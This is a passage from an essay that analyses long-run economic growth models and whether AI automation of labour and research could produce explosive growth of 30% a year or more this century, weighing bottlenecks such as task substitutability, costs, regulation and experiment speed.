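This fits poorly with a smooth curve. Without shocks, a path that reaches infinity in 2047 has world output nearly tripling between 1250 and 1600, while English productivity was flat throughout. England was only a small part of the world, though, and had suffered badly from plague. A start around 1600 also counts against the view that steam engines and factories began modern growth, since they came well over a century later. And if growth rose around 1600, again in the early nineteenth century and again in the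 1930s, the industrial revolution was not a single break.

### Forecasts for this century

The models lead to very different expectations. The figures below for Hanson's model and the additive model were calculated by extending their fitted equations. The middle column shows what to expect if no new mode or break arrives.

| Model | Growth with no new break | A new break |
|---|---|---|
| Single curve, B = 0.55 | Passes 30% around 2041 | Not needed |
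| Hanson, sum of four terms | Stays at about 4.7% | Doubling time from 18 days to 4 years, possibly from the 2030s |
| Hanson, CES | Rises slowly to about 8% by 2100 | Doubling time of 1 to 2 weeks, possibly from the 2060s |
| Garfinkel's single transition | No particular change | No forecast |
| Additive productivity | US productivity growth falls from 0.8% to 0.5% by 2100 | About 3%, if as large as the one in the 1930s |

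Under the additive model, a break as large as the biggest one in modern American history would raise the yearly gain about three and a half times. Productivity would then grow by about 3% a year at first and more slowly after that. Growth of 30% a year would take a break unlike any since 1650. The only precedents are Hanson's two big jumps, which both began in periods for which we have mostly guesses.

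We can't tell from existing data which of these models is right. Distinguishing a single curve from a series of separate eras requires growth rates from within the farming era, and better archaeology may narrow the estimates of those rates, but probably not enough for the test. The data since 1500 count against an abrupt switch from farming to industry, but not against a slow one. The slowdown since the 1970s counts against the single curve and, as Christiano noted, is also unexpected under Hanson's model. Only the additive model predicted the slowdown, and that model was chosen after the slowdown had happened. A fair test would fit each model to the data up to a series of past dates and score its forecasts for the following century. Nobody seems to have published such a test that includes both Hanson's model and Roodman's.

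If new modes do occur, there may be some warning. Hanson suggests that a new mode starts as a small part of the economy that already grows at its own fast rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Christiano describes how this could happen with AI. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would be adding about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy. But Hanson adds that fast-growing sectors are common, and nearly all slow down as the size of the economy around them limits their growth.

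## Why growth sped up and then steadied

Past growth rates can't settle whether growth will speed up again, so it would help to know what caused the acceleration and what stopped it. People who take explosive growth seriously usually attribute the acceleration to feedback between people and ideas, and think the demographic transition broke that feedback.

### The feedback between people and ideas

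Suppose farmers in some region get a better plough. Harvests grow, more children survive, and after a few generations there are more people. The land hasn't expanded, so each person has less of it, and income per person drifts back to roughly what it was. But the region now has more people who might think of the next improvement, so it tends to come sooner.

This works only because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that people can share them without using them up. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones of Stanford, a third economist with that surname, points out that a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. If ideas wore out with use, a population twice as large would have twice as many ideas but would also need twice as many, so its size would be no advantage.

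Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the feedback into a few equations. Let p be the population, A the level of technology, and c the share of output that goes to landowners, which measures how much a shortage of land matters. The amount of land is fixed, so

output = A·p^(1−c)

and income per person is A/p^c. Population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so A/p^c stays at the subsistence level. Population must then grow 1/c times as fast as technology. If land's share is a third, doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people at the old income.

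Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many people there are, so technology grows at the rate k·p, where k is a constant. Together these give

growth rate of population = (k/c)·p

This is the equation g = s·y^B with population in place of output and B equal to 1.

The result depends on improvements staying equally easy to find. If they get harder to find, technology might instead grow at the rate k·p·A^(−β), where a higher β means they get harder faster. Since A rises in proportion to p^c, B becomes 1 − cβ. If land's share, c, is a third and each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, β is 1 and B is two thirds, so growth still accelerates. But Charles Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy since the 1930s. That value would make B zero, and population would have grown at a constant rate. With the same β but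 land's share at a tenth, B would be 0.7.

Nobody knows β for ancient farmers, and even among modern technologies it ranges from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for maize and soybeans. The theory therefore allows the long acceleration but doesn't guarantee it.

### Five places cut off by the sea

Besides fitting his equation to world population, Kremer looked for regions where the feedback between population and technology had run separately. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions, whose people then had almost no contact with each other until about 1500. If these regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so their technology should have improved faster. Land area should have made no difference if technology improved for reasons unrelated to population.

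| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the pace) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none |

In 1500, larger landmasses had more advanced technology. Eurasia was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. Jared Diamond's 1993 Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, on which Kremer drew, describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. The Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The people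 of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

If the four regions that still had people in 1500 were equally likely to rank in any order, the chance that they would match the order of land area would be one in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it one in 120. Those odds overstate the evidence, because size brings other advantages. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which may be enough to explain why Australians didn't take up farming as early. With only five cases, nobody can separate the effect of more people from the effect of better crops.

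The population figures are also uncertain. In 1833 Henry Melville, a newspaper owner in Tasmania, estimated that 20,000 people had lived there before Europeans came. That would make Tasmania's population density about eleven times Kremer's figure for Australia, and density would no longer rise with land area.

Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the differences between them. Kremer set the pace of invention to match the density of Eurasia and Africa, and the model then predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. At that pace, the population of Eurasia and Africa would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer acknowledges that the pace is higher than his data on world population suggest,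 and finds it surprising that such a crude model does this well. The comparison between regions is decent evidence that large, connected populations developed better technology, but not that growth was proportional to population.

### Why Britain and not China

If population were all that mattered, modern growth should have begun in China, which had about 225 million people in 1750, when Europe had 140 million. Kremer replies that techniques spread between countries, so a country's own population need not matter much. He adds that over short periods, differences in how much each person invents can outweigh differences in population. This is reasonable, but it means something besides population decided when and where the industrial revolution happened.

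Economists who stress institutions, such as Douglass North, argue that people invent and invest more when they can keep the proceeds. In 2001, Charles Jones built a model that includes both this effect and the feedback. Roodman considers it the most thorough attempt to fit such a model to history. In the model, the number of new ideas a year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. A larger population multiplies the number by 108, old ideas that help people find new ones multiply it by 4, and stronger property rights multiply it by 245. Jones's model represents property rights as the share of society's resources that goes to paying inventors. Nobody recorded that share for most of history, so the 245 depends heavily on the model.

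Others emphasise energy. Wrigley, one of the two historians who reconstructed England's population, argued that land limits the growth of an economy that gets its food, fuel and fibre from plants, and that coal freed England from this limit. In Kremer's equations, coal would lower c, land's share, so each improvement in technology would support more people. Davidson describes a related model by Hansen and Prescott in which, once technology has advanced far enough, firms switch to a production method that needs less land.

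Cultural explanations include printing, scientific societies and the belief, emphasised by the historian Joel Mokyr, that useful knowledge could improve life. Marriage customs may have mattered too. People in north-western Europe married late and had fewer children, so more of any gain in output could go to higher incomes. Steady productivity growth in England began around 1600, before both steam power and the political settlement of 1688, a common focus of institutional explanations. Neither could have started that growth, but either could have helped it continue.

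The economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory tries to explain the long stagnation, the industrial revolution and the later fall in births together. In the version he published with David Weil in 2000, a larger population makes technology advance faster, as in Kremer's model. Once technology changes quickly enough, education becomes more valuable, and parents have fewer children and educate them better. Educated workers then speed up technology further. Fewer births also hold growth back in this model, and slower growth raises births again, which could keep growth from accelerating without limit. Davidson considers such theories a good explanation, but warns that they are complicated and that economists designed them to reproduce known patterns. France is a difficult case for the theory, because births there began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country had much industry.

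Most of these rival explanations are compatible with the feedback. Better institutions or cheap coal could raise what each inventor achieves, while population determines how many inventors there are. But if institutions or coal caused most of the acceleration, the end of rapid population growth less convincingly explains why growth levelled off. It may have levelled off because countries had finished adopting the new institutions and fuels.

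### When output stopped producing people

Kremer's basic equations assume that population responds instantly to better technology, which is impossible. Suppose births can exceed deaths by at most 3% a year and land's share of income is a third. If technology improves by more than 1% a year, population can't grow fast enough to keep up, and income per person rises. For most of history, technology improved much more slowly than that. But the feedback between population and technology kept speeding up the improvement, so in Kremer's fuller model incomes must eventually rise.

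As people grew richer, they had fewer children. Economists suggest this is partly because higher wages mean that parents, especially mothers, give up more income to look after a child, and because schooling makes each child more expensive. Davidson dates the start of the fall in rich countries' birth rates to around 1880. Worldwide, women had an average of about 5 children in the early 1950s and about 2.5 by the late 2010s.

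This is the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to more people. Extra output now mostly makes the same people richer and gives them more machines. A tractor can do the work of ten farm workers, but it can't produce the inventions that one of them would have.

The dates roughly fit this explanation. Frontier growth stopped rising soon after births began to fall in the rich countries, where most research took place. Worldwide, output and population both kept growing faster until the 1960s. The demographic transition may therefore have ended the acceleration in about 1960.

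The figures for growth by era don't support such an exact date. World growth fell by 1.8 percentage points between 1950–73 and 1973–2000. Slower population growth directly accounts for only about 0.3 points of that fall, and slower growth in income per person for nearly all the rest. A shortage of inventors can't have caused the rest so soon, because even people born in 1970 would not have been doing research before the 1990s. A more likely cause is that Japan and Western Europe had nearly caught up with the United States. The demographic transition can explain why growth did not keep accelerating for another century, but not why it dropped in the 1970s.

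### What kept American growth near 2%

Breaking the feedback should have slowed growth, not just stopped it from accelerating. If ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. This effect can be strong. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but each doubling eventually took 18 times as much research as at the start.

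Charles Jones argues that growth can stay constant only if research effort keeps increasing. In the long run that requires a growing population, since the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. He estimates that income per person eventually grows about a third as fast as population. With the labour force growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by only 0.3% a year. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones divides this growth roughly as follows.

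| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose by nearly a year per decade during the twentieth century, from about 4 years to 13. The share of people with jobs rose from 55% to 62% after 1950, mostly because more women took paid work. Weaker discrimination against women and Black Americans also let more people do the jobs they were best at.

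Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, had already shown how increases in schooling and in the share of researchers could keep growth both steady and above its long-run rate. Both have to keep rising, because the effect of a single increase on growth fades. If ideas get harder to find as fast as he estimates, and an increase in research lifts productivity growth from 1% to 2%, growth falls halfway back, to 1.5%, in about 14 years.

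Some of these figures are rough. Jones says he "pencilled in" the 0.3 points for better use of workers and capital, in effect borrowing an estimate of the gains from weaker discrimination. The 0.7 points for research is what remains after subtracting everything else. His split of the contribution of new ideas between research and population depends on his assumption that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a per cent. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) calculated 0.38% instead, from research effort growing by 4.2% a year and ideas by 1.61%. Using that figure would raise population's contribution only slightly, to about 0.4 points.

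This explains how growth could stay high after the feedback broke, but not why it stayed so steady. Women's employment rose mainly after 1950, and schooling has levelled off since the 1990s. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. It would be a big coincidence if forces with such different timing kept adding up to growth of about 2% a year. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones himself calls American growth over the past 150 years "surprisingly stable".

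### Acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth

Roodman concludes from this difficulty that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. If an economy built a copy of every factory and hired a second workforce just like the first, output would double without new ideas, because both sets of factories could use the old ones. If technology also improved, output would more than double. So when people, machines and technology all increase with output, each round of growth tends to be faster than the last, unless new ideas become very hard to find.

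In Roodman's version, where output feeds back into every input, constant growth essentially never happens. Economists usually produce constant growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Without that assumption, growth is constant only if some parameter has an exact value. In g = s·y^B, for example, B must be exactly 0. Davidson cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of models needs such an exact value.

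There are a few ways to explain steady growth. Charles Jones relies on population growth, which is naturally exponential because living things reproduce in proportion to their number. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. But American population growth has fallen by three quarters without a proportional fall in income growth, though ideas from other countries may have made up some of the difference. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, growth stays steady because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. The model also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms, which Davidson finds implausible.

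One objection is that American income per person has grown steadily, by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and a theory that struggles to explain two centuries of data may be a poor one. Kremer partly answers this by noting that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. The average since 1820 therefore hides some acceleration, but this doesn't explain why growth has been steady since the nineteenth century.

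Growth also doesn't need to be perfectly balanced to look steady for two hundred years. American income per person has risen nearly thirtyfold since 1820. Over that rise, a B of 0.1 would have raised growth from 1.7% to only 2.4%, and a B of −0.1 would have lowered it to 1.2%. Wars, depressions and changes in schooling could easily hide a drift of that size. A B of 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, would have raised growth to 11%.

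The American record rules out strong acceleration in income per person under the conditions of the past two centuries, but it is consistent with either slow acceleration or slow decline. For most of that time, people did nearly all the research, and higher incomes led them to have fewer children. Roodman accepts that growth has been steady but doubts that it must stay so. He thinks the steady period could be a temporary departure from the long acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

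## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If AI could do all the work that people do, it could restore the feedback that the demographic transition broke. A firm that wanted more workers could build them instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up, and it could assign some of them to research.

### Workers that output can buy

A standard growth equation shows what would change:

Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.7

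Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output, just as two identical factories produce twice as much as one. Investment can double capital within a few years, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Labour can't grow much faster than the population.

An input is accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output. AI that could replace any worker would make labour accumulable, so capital and labour could be a single term:

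Y = A·K^d

K now includes AI workers, and d measures how output responds when all the inputs that investment can supply grow together. If d is 1, doubling them doubles output. But d is below 1 if production also needs something investment can't supply, such as land. With d at 1 and no new technology, growth would be exponential, because investing a fixed share of output would add the same percentage to K every year. Growth would speed up only if technology improved too.

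Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the growth rate of technology is proportional to

R^λ·A^(−φ)

R is research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort doubles and stays doubled, the extra growth it brings fades once A is 2^(λ/φ) times what it would otherwise have been. Doubling every input, researchers included, therefore multiplies output by 2^d directly and eventually by a further 2^(λ/φ) through better technology. Growth is super-exponential if the two together more than double output, which requires

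d + λ/φ > 1

Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that American research productivity halves every 13 years. From their work, Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ, close to the one third that Charles Jones uses. With that value and a d of 1, doubling all inputs would eventually raise output 2.5-fold. The condition holds for any d above 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu think estimates for present-day economies are well above that. So growth could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

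The condition narrowly fails in the earlier case where the population in Kremer's model grows at a constant rate. Land's share of a third makes d about 0.67, and adding 0.32 gives 0.99.

Samuel Hammond objects to this reasoning in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) because models of this family are extremely sensitive to d. If d is slightly below 1, growth fades away, and if it is slightly above 1, output races to infinity. That is true when technology is fixed, but when the model includes research, growth accelerates across a wide range of d, from 0.68 up.

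He also doubts that success in one industry carries over to others. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in better ways to make pizza, but those methods may not help if its customers start wanting hamburgers. But the 0.32 comes from productivity in the whole American economy, so it should already reflect such losses. He expects the figure to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, and this objection is harder to answer. If it fell to 0.1, d would have to exceed 0.9, and even a small role for land or minerals could prevent acceleration.

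Meeting the condition is not enough by itself to produce 30% growth. If d is 1 and λ/φ is 0.32, the scale effect B is roughly 1 − 1/1.32, or 0.24, less than half of Roodman's estimate from history. At that value, growth would take about 125 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Explosive growth this century would therefore require a sudden jump in the growth rate once AI could replace workers, and the size of that jump depends on how much an AI worker costs.

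### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the jump with a second model, in which technology stands still and the economy invests only in capital and AI workers. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the price of enough 2023 hardware to match one estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second.

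Other defensible estimates of the cost per AI worker are ten times higher, at $150,000, which gives growth of about 6% in the same model. Computer hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years, so about eight years at that rate would make up the difference. But the $15,000 estimate covers only computation. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%.

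The estimate also assumes that software can get as much work out of a given amount of computation as the brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even then, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. A large AI workforce would first need many more chip factories and power stations.

The basic result doesn't depend on this one model. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) expect fully automated production to raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. The remaining question is what happens if automation is only partial.

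### If some tasks stay human

*The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, about what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do now. Besiroglu thought it 65% likely that growth would be at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%.

Clancy starts from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing something takes many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, invention goes no faster at first, because the other half take as long as before. If the displaced workers retrain and help with the remaining tasks, invention takes half as long. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, while every task needs 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find, the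 two effects cancel and growth stays at 2% for as long as this continues. Clancy thinks this fairly describes the twentieth century, when people automated a great deal and growth didn't speed up.

How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, as on an assembly line, it doesn't help at all. At 0.5, tasks are still poor substitutes, and if x is the amount of work going into each task, output is

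Y = 1 / (average of 1/x over all tasks)

Suppose x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. AI then automates 90% of tasks, making x effectively infinite for them. Their 1/x is 0, so the average of 1/x falls to 0.1 and output rises to 10. Spread over 20 years, this tenfold rise is growth of about 12% a year. Growth then stops, because more machines can't help with the last 10% of tasks.

This assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor, and output rises 100-fold, or about 26% a year for 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use this version. The table gives both versions for different elasticities, with people still doing 10% of tasks.

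| Elasticity | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Growth over 20 years | Output if they move | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0% a year | 10 times | 12% a year |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 5% | 27 times | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 12% | 100 times | 26% |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 31% | 2,150 times | 47% |

Growth rises sharply towards the end of the period, which the averages don't show. At an elasticity of 0.5, if displaced workers move to other tasks and AI takes over the same number of tasks each year, growth is about 10% in the first year and 110% in the twentieth. It exceeds 30% in each of the last five years. Even if the displaced workers stay idle, growth exceeds 30% in the last two. Partial automation could therefore produce explosive growth, but only temporarily.

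All these figures depend on the automated tasks becoming practically free. If AI only raised the work going into each task tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated. The figures also depend on the share of tasks left to people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might not happen if the share were 25% and the elasticity about a third. Output would then rise eightfold, or 11% a year over 20 years. They think both numbers are pessimistic, but say people might keep a quarter of tasks for themselves if they couldn't trust AI systems with important decisions.

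### How weak the weak links are

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks of this kind weak links, since an economy in which every task is essential can't produce more than its scarcest task allows. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They argue that estimates for capital and labour are too high for this purpose because those include firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines.

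Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making something that accounts for 3% of costs free adds only about 1.3% to output, if nothing else changes.

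Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Moving tasks from people to fast-improving machines produced most of the growth, but growth stayed steady because the remaining human tasks held it back. This supports Clancy's reading of the last century. The measurement is rough, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

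They then projected the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, incomes become infinite in about 2060. The numbers are preliminary, but growth keeps rising in both cases, for at least fifty years in the first and until it explodes in the second. The explosion happens only after machines take over the last human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

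*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, mostly disputes the timing of automation. He notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Data on past automation can't settle the disagreement, because Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model to decades in which engineers designed a new machine for each job, and one AI system might learn many jobs at once.

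Besiroglu argued in the debate that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and firms had to reorganise around them, whereas an AI that could do whatever a person can do would fit into existing jobs. He added that more computing power could do some of the work that engineers used to do. He expected computing power to go from enough to automate the first 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades. Clancy replied that computing power for AI had grown enormously over the previous decade without any effect on economic growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down.

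Even if automation is eventually complete, the growth rate depends heavily on how long it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in output, which would mean growth of 12% a year if spread over 80 years and 30% a year over 35. They think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. It could take longer if automation stalled on general-purpose robots, a possibility they consider one of the more compelling objections.

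### Land, energy and slow experiments

Clancy's list of bottlenecks includes things that intelligence alone can't produce, such as rare metals and time. Besiroglu answers that a scarce material can stop growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with much better technology, and its supply can't be increased about tenfold even with great effort. The test is reasonable, but nobody in the debate applied it to particular materials.

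Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise about 100-fold before land or energy ran short, even without improvements in efficiency. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the energy that arrives from the sun. At 30% growth a year, a 100-fold rise would take under 18 years, so these limits would end explosive growth quickly but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

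How fast people and machines could build on that land is a separate problem. China's growth peaked at about 15% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that rate with AI's help is not far-fetched. But China was catching up, and an economy at the frontier would have to design new factories instead of copying existing ones.

Research also takes time because crops grow at their own speed, diseases take years to progress, and engineers learn from one rocket's failure before they build the next. Besiroglu suggests that a thousand times more research effort would allow many experiments at once, better designs, and simulations in place of some tests. A company could launch a hundred rockets in a month instead of one a year. Clancy calls these replies speculative, and parallel tests can't replace a sequence in which each test depends on the result of the last.

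The effect of such delays is easier to work out than their length. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI capability can't approach infinity at a finite date, known as a singularity, unless the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If each round must take at least a month, this rules out a singularity, but capability could still grow faster than any exponential. The same reasoning applied to the economy would easily allow growth of 30% a year.

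### Laws and the wish for human company

Governments could also slow AI down to protect the public or jobs. Drug companies need approval after clinical trials, builders need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects lawmakers to adapt such rules to AI eventually, but slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They argue that the gains would tempt every country to deploy AI, and that controls would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. (Besiroglu estimates that training costs fall about 60% a year, which would cut them to a ten-thousandth over ten years.) They cite England's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament abandoned the effort.

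That example is weaker than it looks, because England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines while using them itself. A government that bars AI systems from practising medicine restricts its own hospitals, which it can inspect. Besiroglu himself grants that regulation probably slowed nuclear power and human genetic engineering. But regulation would hold down world growth only if most large economies kept such rules for decades.

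People may also want some services from other people, however good the machines are. They go to concerts even though better recordings exist, and many prefer a teacher in the room. Hammond gives the example of baristas, who earn over $17 an hour in Washington although machines can already pour coffee. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on this kind of work, whose productivity hardly rises.

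In the worked example, tasks that people insist on leaving to humans have the same effect as tasks that AI can't do. If the elasticity is 0.5 and every displaced worker moves into the remaining human tasks, output still rises 16-fold when a quarter of tasks stay human, but only fourfold when half do. Spread over 20 years, those increases amount to growth of 15% and 7% a year. So a preference for human services would probably have to cover a large part of the economy to prevent very fast growth, but a much smaller part would be enough to end it. Besiroglu did not answer this point in the debate, and there is little evidence on it, since for most services nobody has yet had to choose between a human and an AI version.

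Hammond adds that consumers are a limit, because even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a bigger population raises total output without making anyone richer, whereas AI workers don't count as consumers, so the extra output would have to go to the same people. They reply that those people could consume much more, because giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new products.

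Clancy expects these obstacles to accumulate, with materials holding back one industry and licences or missing data another, but he doesn't claim that any one of them would be enough. If five independent obstacles each had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, at least one would do so about two times in three. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that several of the obstacles matter more if the elasticity is low, so they aren't independent and this kind of calculation overstates the risk. After reviewing nine objections, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu called any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable, given sufficiently advanced AI.

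### Starting with AI research

AI might be able to restart the acceleration by automating only AI research at first. Better AI would then do more research, and might automate the rest of the economy sooner. Several models from 2026 cover this smaller feedback loop.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and only software improves. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But no output is being reinvested in more hardware, so λ/φ has to exceed 1 by itself, which is a stricter condition than for the whole economy. An economy-wide figure of 0.32 would fall far short, so the argument for acceleration relies on ideas being easier to find in software than in the economy as a whole.

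*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a second condition. AI must keep getting more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must keep learning new ones. If only efficiency improves, progress runs into bottlenecks, and if AI only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more of them. Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability by how many times each doubles when total research effort doubles, and both must exceed 1. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which could be another bottleneck.

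Hardware can improve as well. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and the loops with better odds are also slower, because building factories takes time.

Davidson and colleagues model how accelerating AI progress could accelerate economic growth. In their model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, the model reaches a singularity within six years when all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors are automated.

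The six-year result differs sharply from the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti find, although both models let automation speed up research. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't change their result if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once machines do every task. But the six-year result assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. Economists also haven't measured some of the quantities that decide between such results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes economic feedback.

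### What history contributes

The long-run record gives this argument some support. If more people once led to more ideas and faster growth, the central mechanism has already operated for thousands of years, even though the supply of land was fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate how often new obstacles appear. They count one, slow population growth, during a roughly thirtyfold rise in the growth rate since the farming era. A simple rule for estimating the probability of rare events then gives about a 40% chance that another will appear before the growth rate rises another tenfold. They lower this estimate after looking at particular obstacles, and one past case is very weak evidence either way.

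The historical feedback worked through people, however, and a new person could eventually do any job that existing people did. A village with twice as many adults had twice as many ploughmen, midwives and potential inventors, so no task fell behind for lack of workers. Since the industrial revolution, people have instead automated some tasks and kept doing the rest, and American growth stayed near 2% for well over a century. An AI that could do every job at an affordable price would be like the additional villagers. One that could do 90% of them would be more like a very capable version of earlier machines, and would have to spread much faster than they did to produce even a temporary explosion in growth.

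We can't learn from the historical record which of these AI will be, because that depends on future engineering and costs. The record is also consistent with institutions or cheap energy having caused much of the past acceleration, in which case more workers would help less. Erdil and Besiroglu find their growth models persuasive even if the models are wrong about history, since two identical factories should produce twice as much as one whatever caused the industrial revolution. Much of the case for premise 3 therefore doesn't rest on history.

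## Whether present growth can last, and what limits imply

People who find 30% growth absurd usually expect growth to continue at about its present rate. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that sustaining even the present rate is impossible in the long run. His argument, adapted from the blog Overcoming Bias, has five steps.

1. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will become about 3×10^70 times as large.
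2. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
3. An economy is very unlikely to fit several of today's world economies into each atom.
4. So growth at the present rate must end within about 10,000 years, which makes it a brief episode in history.
5. So we should take three alternatives seriously: stagnation, explosion and collapse.

### Six world economies per atom

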